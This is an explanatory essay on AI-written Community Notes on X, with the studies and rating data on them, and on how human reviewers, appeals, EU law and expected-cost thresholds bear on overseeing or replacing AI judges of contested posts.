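Li and Bakker ran their AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 42,521 contributors gave these notes 108,169 ratings. The raters were ordinary contributors, whereas earlier studies had relied on benchmarks, experts or paid participants. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written.

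For each note, Li and Bakker calculated the percentage of ratings that were "helpful", then averaged across notes.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between individual notes and raters. For a rater at the exact political centre, AI notes scored 0.104 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.785 for human notes. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. For a rater with factor f, their estimates imply an advantage of:

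0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives an advantage of 0.100 at f = −0.5 but only 0.013 at f = +0.5, falling to zero at about +0.55. When Li and Bakker instead sorted raters into three groups, the advantage among right-leaning raters was about 0.01. The AI notes had a clear advantage among left-leaning and centrist raters, but almost none among right-leaning raters once the model adjusted for other differences.

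Judging by the reasons they ticked, raters seem to have preferred AI notes for their sourcing and tone. On posts with both AI and human notes, they credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). There is no sign that they found AI notes more accurate. When they were less than fully satisfied, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%).

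Despite these ratings, X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of this gap to timing. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag the post. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings and appear in a more prominent position. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22.

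The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every score towards zero, and notes with few ratings have less evidence to resist the pull. In a simplified version, a note's score is its underlying appeal multiplied by n / (n + k), where n is the number of ratings and k is the strength of the pull. Suppose two notes have the same appeal of 0.50, and k is 10:

- With 22 ratings, the score is 0.50 × 22/32 = 0.34.
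- With 51 ratings, the score is 0.50 × 51/61 = 0.42.

If the minimum were 0.40, X would display only the note with 51 ratings, although raters like both equally.

The AI writer also covered many posts that no human contributor had written about, and these posts attracted fewer raters. Li and Bakker's counts imply about 17 usable ratings per AI note on these posts, compared with about 44 per note on posts that had both AI and human notes.

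Several checks support the timing explanation. When Li and Bakker compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X had displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9% and 27.0%. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

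However, these checks leave out most of the data. The one-hour comparison includes only 190 of the 1,614 AI notes. In another comparison, which used the platform's own scores and weighted each post equally, the AI note beat the human note only 46.4% of the time, though the margin of error just included 50%. By the raters' standards, this AI writer was about as good as people, and perhaps slightly better. Late notes are still a problem for readers, because even a good note doesn't help them if it never collects enough ratings.

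The AI writer searched the web and X before writing, and raters liked its sources, so the study isn't evidence that an AI can judge well without looking things up. The AI's lead over human writers was especially clear on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, which often takes special tools to detect. The comparison also wasn't purely between AI and people, because 2.6% of the human notes cited Grok.

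### Seven months of data and eight dominant accounts

R Street Institute examined notes by all writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts and 8.9% of the human notes. This doesn't contradict Li and Bakker, who compared notes on the same posts, because AI accounts and people in R Street's data often wrote about different posts. The AI accounts could submit notes only on posts they classified as misleading, whereas people classified the post as not misleading in 17.6% of their notes.

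The AI accounts may have done better than human writers in R Street's data only because they picked posts on which any competent note would do well. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were all on posts that the AI writer had also chosen, and X displayed 18.0% of them. That equals the average for AI notes in R Street's data and is twice the average for human notes.

R Street prefers another measure, which it calls the verdict success rate:

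verdict success rate = helpful notes / (helpful notes + not-helpful notes)

On this measure, which leaves out notes still waiting for a verdict, AI notes scored 88.8% (5,673 of 6,391) and human notes 68.5% (35,118 of 51,248). R Street projects that X would display another 6,193 AI notes if raters judged 7,040 that they had neglected. This assumes that the neglected notes would do as well as those already judged, but raters may have skipped many of them because they saw no need for a correction. R Street also uses its results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms, so its most favourable projections deserve some caution.

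AI notes made up 13.9% of the visible notes in the seven months R Street studied. Indicator found that in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts alone wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. It describes their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and reports that the languages and topics the bots cover reflect how the operators set them up. A bot that habitually misreads a certain kind of joke can repeat the mistake across thousands of posts.

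Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. Raters did approve each of those notes, but the number also depends on how many drafts the bots submit. X has since described its own AI writer, Community Writer, in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The paper also presents the software's prompts and training code, so outsiders can inspect how it works, which they usually can't do with the other AI accounts.

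### Whether agreement tracks truth

All these scores measure what raters thought of a note. Neither Li and Bakker nor R Street compared the notes with an independent assessment of their accuracy. A high score is evidence of accuracy only if people with different views are more likely to agree on true notes than on false ones.

For partisan claims, there is good reason to expect this. Suppose that raters on both sides approve a true note 80% of the time. A false note that flatters the right wins over 60% of right-leaning raters but only 10% of left-leaning ones. If one rater from each side judges independently, the chances that both approve are:

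- true note: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- false partisan note: 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

The true note is then more than ten times as likely to be approved by both sides. But suppose another false note has no political slant, a calm tone and two respectable links, and 60% of raters on each side approve it. Both raters approve it 36% of the time, so the true note is less than twice as likely to get both approvals. Bridging filters out mistakes that appeal to one side, but is much less effective against mistakes that look convincing to everyone. AI notes may be especially likely to contain convincing mistakes, because raters already find them neutral and well sourced.

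The AI-written draft that misdated MSNBC's protest footage never won approval, but one rejected draft doesn't show how many false notes get through.

Bridging can also keep true notes off posts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes an AI that writes notes on claims about American elections. Its developer approves each draft before submitting it, and learned that raters may not approve a correction even when it is accurate and neutrally worded. If many people on one side believe that officials rig elections, their ratings can block a note that shows otherwise. R Street likewise warns that corrections on war and politics are among the most valuable and the least likely to reach readers. A missing note is therefore not evidence that a post is true.

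The election bot also had trouble finding the facts, as Grok does with breaking news. Polling hours are easy to check on an official website, but many rumours start with a video or photograph of something that has just happened in one place.

Organised groups can try to get a visible note removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed without evidence that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting it earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journal found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Because a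 visible note needs support from raters with different viewpoints, a campaign may only have to turn one group against it.

Raters also reject notes for reasons other than accuracy. On posts with both AI and human notes, Li and Bakker found that raters ticked "note not needed" in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes or opinions literally. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

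A note can have true premises but still represent the post unfairly or make an irrelevant point. A single helpfulness score can't distinguish this failure from a factual error, although the reasons that raters select can. A reader who wants to know whether a post is accurate would learn more from "the note is correct, but the post was a joke" than from the absence of a note.

### When drafts outgrow the raters

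The number of AI drafts can grow much faster than the number of people willing to read them. R Street counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. X limits note submissions to 250 requests a day, according to its developer documentation. If this limit applies to each account, one AI writer could submit about 7,500 notes a month, and eight could submit 60,000, roughly as many as all human writers together.

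If the number of drafts doubled while the number of ratings stayed the same, the average note would get half as many ratings. In the earlier example, the note with 51 ratings would get about 25, and its score would fall from 0.42 to 0.36. X would stop displaying it, even though its raters liked it as much as before.

So far, AI notes have used raters' time more efficiently than human notes. R Street calculates that raters gave AI notes 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. The choice of posts may also explain part of this difference. R Street estimates that raters spent 6,900 hours on AI notes that they judged unnecessary.

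X already tries to ration its raters' attention. Miller and colleagues describe entry tests for AI writers, quotas based on how often raters approve a writer's notes, and software that predicts which posts deserve a note and rejects weak drafts. They conclude from a June 2026 evaluation that AI notes add to what human contributors produce instead of merely replacing it. That is X's assessment of its own programme, so a similar result from outside researchers would be more convincing.

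X has also experimented with giving people a larger part in the writing. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when a user requests one and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. This may save drafts that raters would otherwise reject, but each round of suggestions takes more of the contributors' time.

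Li and colleagues suggest reusing notes that raters have already approved when the same claim appears again. This could save a lot of work on recurring rumours, but the note has to match the claim in the new post. For example, a note about the retracted bed-net trial would mislead readers under a post that cites a different trial of the same programme.

R Street proposes showing raters notes by writers with good records first, and adding AI raters whose votes count less than human votes. Giving proven writers priority would save time, but it could entrench the few accounts that already dominate. Adding AI raters would be harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' argument, because AI would then share in the rating that is supposed to make the notes trustworthy. If AI only sorted the queue, people would still cast all the votes, but a note that stayed at the bottom of a long queue would get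 no votes and never appear.

Li and colleagues prefer to help the raters, for example by having one AI model attack a note and another defend it. Raters may need help of this kind. R Street assumes in its estimates that a person spends 90 seconds on each rating, including reading the post and evaluating the note's sources. In that time, a rater can see that a note on the bed-net post links to a journal, but may not be able to determine whether the retracted trial is the one the post cites.

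## What human oversight must be able to do

People use "human oversight" for roles that differ in what the person sees, what they can change and how long they have to check. A Community Notes rater can vote against an AI-written note but may not have time to read the trial behind it. Judges hearing appeals can spend hours on one case, though they never see the cases nobody appeals.

### Four arrangements

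An AI judge can work under a person in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can change | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with AI advice | The post, the critique and the AI's advice | The whole verdict | About as long as judging without AI |
| Approving each verdict | The AI's verdict, usually with reasons | Each verdict, before it takes effect | Often a minute or two, because every verdict waits for a person |
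| Reviewing appeals or samples | Disputed or randomly chosen cases | Those verdicts, usually after publication | Longer for each of these cases, none for the rest |
| Setting rules and auditing results | Instructions, error rates and complaints | The standards, the model, or whether to use AI at all | Days or weeks, but not for individual verdicts |

In the bed-net dispute, a moderator who decides with AI advice would read the post and look for the retraction notice. A moderator who approves the AI's verdicts would see "misleading: the journal retracted this trial" and choose whether to open the link. Someone who reviews appeals would see the case only if the author or critic objected. An auditor might never see the case, but could discover that the AI often confuses trials with similar names.

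Appeals and random samples find different errors. An author has a reason to appeal when the AI wrongly calls a post misleading, but not when it wrongly clears one. A random sample includes both kinds of mistake. Suppose an AI judge issues 10,000 verdicts and 500 are wrong. A reviewer who checks 200 at random will find about 10 errors, enough to estimate an error rate between 2% and 8%, but the other 490 errors remain. A platform that wants to correct individual mistakes and know how common they are needs both appeals and samples.

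### RoastMyPost

RoastMyPost, the blog-reviewing tool that denied the existence of recent models, is designed for people who decide with AI advice. Its developer released it in December 2025. The software splits a draft into chunks and runs separate checks on them, including these four:

- The fact check looks up claims with Perplexity and then forms a judgement.
- The fallacy check compares passages with a list of common errors, without searching the web.
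- The mathematics check runs calculations through ordinary software and asks a language model only if that fails.
- The link check tests whether a web page exists at each address.

On the bed-net post, the mathematics check should confirm that $2,000,000 divided by $4,000 is 500. The link check would confirm that the trial's page exists, but the page might well stay up after a retraction. The fact check has to find the retraction, and the fallacy check has to find the missing premise about diminishing returns.

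Early users reported many false positives. One had written about *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario featuring a company called OpenBrain, and the fact check flagged him for believing that the company was real. Another had put his justifications in the second half of a post, and the fallacy check flagged leaps of logic in the introduction. The tool marked a third user's main thesis false based on the same arguments he was arguing against. It also found real mistakes, including a technical error about how language models work.

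These anecdotes don't give an error rate. Most of the tool's checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are better, but some of the mistakes came from the tool's design. A model given only the introduction can't take into account what the author argues later, however capable it is. RoastMyPost's final step reads the whole post and removes weak comments, but it evidently didn't remove enough. The developer preferred flagging too many possible errors to flagging too few, and advised users to treat the results as flags for a person to review, not as publicly authoritative.

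That advice suits a tool for authors, who know what they meant and can dismiss a mistaken flag in seconds. The same flag would do far more harm if a platform displayed it under the published post. Readers would not know that the justification came later, and the author would have to persuade someone to remove the flag.

### A queue of 1,000 claims

False positives cause more trouble when most of the claims are true. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true ones. It has therefore found 80% of the false claims and cleared 90% of the true ones, which sounds good, but fewer than half of its flags are right:

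80 / (80 + 90) = 47%

A reviewer now goes through the 170 flags. If each takes ten minutes to check properly, the work takes about 28 hours. The result depends on whether the reviewer has that much time.

| Who decides | False claims labelled false | True claims labelled false | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Careful reviewer, right about 90% of flags | 72 | 9 | 37 |
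| Hurried reviewer who approves 90% of flags unread | 72 | 81 | 109 |
| Hurried reviewer who dismisses 90% of flags unread | 8 | 9 | 101 |

The careful reviewer removes most of the wrong flags but also removes eight right ones. The reviewer who approves almost every flag leaves 81 true claims labeled false, now with a person's approval. A reviewer tired of false alarms may instead dismiss almost every flag. That produces fewer errors than the checker alone, but 92 of the 100 false claims go uncaught, so the checker is of almost no use.

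These reviewers can't find the 20 false claims that the checker missed, because nobody shows them the other 830 claims. Checking all 830 would take another 138 hours. Checking a random sample of 83 would take about 14 hours and find two false claims on average, enough to show that the checker misses some.

An operator also can't judge reviewers by how often they overrule the checker. The careful reviewer rejects 89 of the 170 flags, or 52%. Someone who flips a coin for each flag rejects about 50%, but leaves 105 errors, compared with the careful reviewer's 37. The operator can distinguish them by adding claims it already knows to be true or false and seeing which ones the reviewer gets right.

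### Verified, rejected or unresolved

Reviewers need to know whether a flag means that the checker found a document contradicting the claim or only that it found nothing to support the claim. The developer of Ancestor, an experimental program that scores citations by fixed rules, proposes three labels. A claim is "verified" if it passed the required checks, "rejected" if it failed at least one, and "unresolved" if the system lacks the information or authority to decide.

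A simulation with Ancestor illustrates why two labels are not enough. The program examined about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. It rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and none of the genuine ones, but let the other 33 fabrications through. A rejection was therefore good evidence of a problem, but passing was weak evidence that a citation was genuine. The developer had invented the fake citations, some with obvious signs of conspiracy theories, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would do on real posts.

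The labels could save the reviewer of the 1,000 claims a lot of time. Suppose the checker found a document contradicting 60 of the 170 claims it flagged and lacked support for the other 110. If 54 of the 60 flags are right but only 26 of the 110 are, the reviewer can confirm most of the rejections by reading one document each. That leaves more time for the unresolved claims, where about three flags in four are wrong.

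RoastMyPost's fact check could use the same distinction. A user complained that it disputed a claim about aggressive tactics after a short search found only official denials. Marking the claim "unresolved" would have been more accurate than treating the denials as an answer.

"Verified" is the riskiest of the three labels, because readers will take it to mean "true". If the only required checks were that a link works and a quotation appears on the page, the bed-net post could be labelled "verified" even if it cited a retracted trial. With a clumsier label such as "quotation found, retraction status not checked", readers would know what they still need to find out.

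### Why reviewers miss errors

The hurried reviewer who approves almost everything may have automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The 20 false claims that the checker never flagged can lead to omission errors, and the 90 true claims that it flagged can lead to commission errors.

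Expertise only partly protects reviewers from trusting an AI that is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they believed was an AI gave wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experienced radiologists were misled less but still made many more mistakes. The paper also reports that recruiters who had a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen an AI judge get 50 objections right may accept its next verdict without reading the objection.

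Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. An interface that lets a moderator approve a verdict with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it will therefore lead to too many approvals.

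An AI's reasons can make reviewers less likely to catch mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether AI-generated answers were accurate. People relied on the answers more when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document, and they missed errors as a result. Showing them relevant passages from the document, without a recommendation, made them rely on the answers less and generally worked better.

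The legal scholar Ben Green draws a stronger conclusion from evidence of this kind. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". His argument has two steps:

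1. Most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without fixing them, and shift the blame for errors to the people who operate them.

People who are free to disagree with an algorithm do not always disagree at the right times. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but Green reports that they typically do so in harmful ways and treat Black defendants more punitively than white defendants with the same score.

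Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the person is only rubber-stamping its decisions. Green replies that if officials trust an algorithm only when people regularly override it, they should improve it or stop using it. The coin-flipping reviewer supports part of his point by showing that frequent disagreement doesn't prove careful review. But the careful reviewer also correctly rejected more than half of the flags. A checker with many false positives can still be useful if reviewers have time to review its flags.

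Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions about people, and it dates from before chatbots became common. A reviewer can look up the answer when checking a claim about a retraction, but not when checking a prediction that a defendant will commit a crime. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many algorithmic errors. His conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for claims that a reviewer can check against a document, but more plausible for judgements about how much an objection matters.

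He does not recommend leaving decisions to algorithms. He would require a government agency to justify its choice of algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. Most of that work falls to people who set rules and audit results. A platform could do something similar by publishing a test of how well its AI judge and human reviewers perform together, including on claims the AI gets wrong.

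### When people and AI do better together

A test of this kind should compare people working with the AI against the AI alone, as well as against people alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured all three. Combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

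Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same procedure for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
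| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for choosing between their own opinion and the AI's.

Most of these experiments predate current chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI, found the same pattern across 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain.

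The update is also an example of oversight by sampling. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and want larger independent audits, since an error in the agents' reading could affect every later result.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI worked better when each did a different part of the task. That finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the earlier review, only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance, too few to establish an effect. But dividing the work makes sense for judging a critique. An AI could find the retraction notice and the cited trial, and a person could decide whether they match and how much the post's conclusion depends on the trial.

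Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way to combine people with an AI that was more accurate overall than the people were. At Google DeepMind, they tested an AI fact-checker with web search on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

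Confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI therefore turned about 30 wrong verdicts into right ones:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best on the same sentences. However, a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

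They then gave the raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did better on sentences the AI had got right but worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations from web pages, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had got right and did not fall on those it had got wrong. With this kind of help and a majority vote, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy.

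In a later round, raters from the same pool had become much better at the task, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now made them worse at it. An arrangement that works when a platform launches it may therefore need retesting as reviewers gain experience and the model changes.

Jain and colleagues also discouraged caution in their experiment by counting "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer and grouping "unsupported" and "disputed" with "inaccurate". Those distinctions could be the most useful part of a verdict on a contested post.

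### Contesting a ruling

Reviewers can learn about some mistakes from the people they affect. *LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes how commenters might challenge an AI moderator. The host writes the site's standards, such as being polite or relying on facts, and a language model checks each draft comment against them. If a draft fails, the model explains why and may suggest different wording.

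The commenter can revise the draft or spend "override points" to post it anyway. One way to get points would be to buy them. The comment appears at once and also goes to a human moderator, who decides independently whether the model was right. The site refunds the money only if the moderator sides with the commenter.

This has advantages over an ordinary appeal. The comment is visible while the moderator considers it, which matters in a discussion that may be over by the next day. The stake discourages hopeless appeals, so the moderator has more time for the other appeals. The host can also see which rules people most often pay to override, and rewrite them.

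But a $10 stake matters much more to some commenters than to others. The site also earns money whenever its own moderator rejects an appeal, which gives it a reason to reject too many. Sending the money to a charity would remove that incentive, but the stake would still be unfair to commenters who can't afford to lose $10. Free points for people with a record of successful appeals might help with both problems. The proposal includes no trial results, so we don't know how commenters would behave.

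### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act would limit such a scheme, because it requires platforms to handle complaints free of charge. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform may use automation to make its initial decision on a post. When it restricts a post, it must give the affected user its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain.

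Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not leave those decisions to automation alone. The article sets no minimum time for each complaint and no limit on how many one person may supervise at once. If a platform lets an AI draft the answers, the wording alone doesn't guarantee that the supervising staff will open the journal's notice.

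Article 20 lets people complain when a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, suspends a service or account, or restricts someone's ability to earn money because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20 would apply if a platform hid the bed-net post for breaking a rule against misleading claims. If Grok only replies that the post is misleading and the platform does nothing else, that reply does not appear to be one of the listed decisions.

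Small platforms are exempt from these complaint rules unless regulators have designated them as very large based on their number of users. Users of covered platforms who are still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified independent body. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Users can also go to court.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An AI's verdict that a post about bed nets is misleading would rarely have such an effect by itself, but closing the account of someone who earns a living on the platform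 might.

Green warns that, read literally, Article 22 lets an organisation avoid it by adding a person who approves everything, although regulators have said in guidance that rubber-stamping is not enough. The European Commission proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from what EDRi calls a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

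Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, but it does not generally apply to post moderation. It covers high-risk AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, but not post moderation. The other way a system can count as high-risk under the Act involves regulated products, such as medical devices.

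A system could still qualify because of its purpose. Annex III covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A bot that posts slanted fact-checks to win votes would fit that description, but one that corrects polling hours probably would not. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also covers AI that helps dispute resolution bodies interpret facts and apply the law, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It is uncertain whether that includes the bodies that hear disputes under the Digital Services Act, since they cannot issue binding settlements.

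The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A 2026 amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

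## When an AI should replace human judgement

An AI replaces human judgement when its verdict takes effect without a person judging the case. If a platform labels the bed-net post "misleading" as soon as its model reaches that verdict, the model has replaced a moderator, even if the author can appeal afterwards. An AI-written Community Note does not replace human judgement, because people still vote on it. European law requires staff to supervise decisions on complaints but allows platforms to automate the first decision on a post, so they have to choose which cases need a person from the start.

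### Statistical and clinical prediction

The best general argument for replacement comes from research comparing human judgement with simple formulas, which began decades before language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after prison. The predictions used information such as test scores and case histories, which was either weighed by a clinician or combined by a formula. In nearly all the studies, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to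 16%.

A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a clinician may be swayed by a vivid interview or fatigue. In Grove's review, experience did not close the gap between clinicians and formulas. Someone could argue from this evidence that operators should automate by default, and that defenders of human review should have to prove that it helps.

Some of the conditions behind these results don't hold for contested posts. Researchers can use records of whether released prisoners were arrested again to set a formula's weights and count its mistakes, but no later event settles whether a post was "misleading". Authors can also reword their posts once they learn what triggers a label, which makes past cases a poorer guide to new ones. A language model is less consistent than a formula, too. Adding the same four scores always gives the same total, but Grok gave replies within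 the same minute that confirmed and denied the destruction of one airport.

Meehl described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Disputes about posts often involve facts of this kind. Last month's retraction or this spring's net distribution could overturn a sensible estimate, and a closed-book judge has no access to either.

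The argument still applies to judgements with a clear outcome. A journal has either retracted a trial or not, so an operator can compare thousands of AI verdicts with journals' notices and learn how often the AI is wrong. But a clear outcome does not guarantee that the AI will judge better than a person. Few studies have directly compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, and those rarely favour the rules. The two often differ mainly in how many diagnoses they miss to avoid false alarms. An operator choosing between an AI and a person therefore has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

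### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an operator can either publish the AI's verdict or send the case to a reviewer. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's verdict is right.
- C is the cost of publishing a wrong verdict.
- h is the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay.
- e is the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong.

Publishing the AI's verdict has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. A review costs h every time, plus an average of eC for the reviewer's mistakes. Automation is cheaper when:

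(1 − p)C < h + eC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > 1 − e − h/C

If an error costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.86. The operator accepts an AI slightly less accurate than the reviewer because the saving on reviews makes up for the extra errors.

Increasing the cost of an error to 1,000 raises the threshold only to 0.896, and no cost can raise it above 0.90, the reviewer's accuracy. The rule's most controversial consequence is therefore that it favours automation whenever the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, however serious the errors are.

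The error rate e has to be measured on real reviewers working on the same kind of case. A reviewer who approves everything lets through all of the AI's mistakes, so the review costs h and prevents no errors. This is a reason to improve or abandon the review, but it does not make the AI more accurate.

The rule also fails if the operator takes p from an overconfident model. Suppose the model's stated confidence is 90%, but only 75% of its judgements at that confidence are correct. The operator expects automation to cost 10 per case, compared with 14 for a review, but it actually costs 25. Over 10,000 cases, the operator would expect to save 40,000 compared with reviewing every case, but would lose 110,000.

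Operators may also set the threshold too low by counting only their own losses. A wrong label on the bed-net post might cost the charity 100 in lost donations but cost the platform only 20 in complaints. Using C = 20 instead of 100 lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.70, so the platform will automate many cases that it should review. Quick, effective appeals can lower the true cost. If they prevented half the harm from wrong verdicts, C would fall from 100 to 50, and the threshold from 0.86 to 0.82.

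A single value of C is too simple when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let A be the cost of a false accusation, in which the AI calls an accurate post misleading, and M the cost of a missed error, in which it clears a misleading post. If q is the chance that the post is misleading, labelling it costs (1 − q)A on average and clearing it costs qM. With a reviewer who makes 10% mistakes in each direction, a review costs:

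h + 0.1 × (1 − q)A + 0.1 × qM

The operator chooses the cheapest of the three. With h = 4, this gives two thresholds, and a person judges the cases between them.

| Kind of post | A | M | AI clears the post if q is below | AI labels the post if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 100 | 100 | 14% | 86% |
| False accusation worse | 200 | 50 | 37% | 95% |
| Dangerous medical claim | 200 | 1,000 | 3% | 63% |

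An operator that worries about smearing authors should demand strong evidence before its AI labels a post, but can let the AI clear posts fairly freely. For a post that calls a dangerous drug safe, the operator should instead demand strong evidence before the AI clears it, and let the AI label it fairly freely.

### Choosing which verdicts to trust

In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters and can reject a character instead of guessing. If a rejection causes a loss of r and an error a loss of C, the machine should give its best guess only when the chance that the guess is right exceeds 1 − r/C. When a rejected case goes to a reviewer, r is h + eC. In the first example r is 14, so the threshold is again 0.86.

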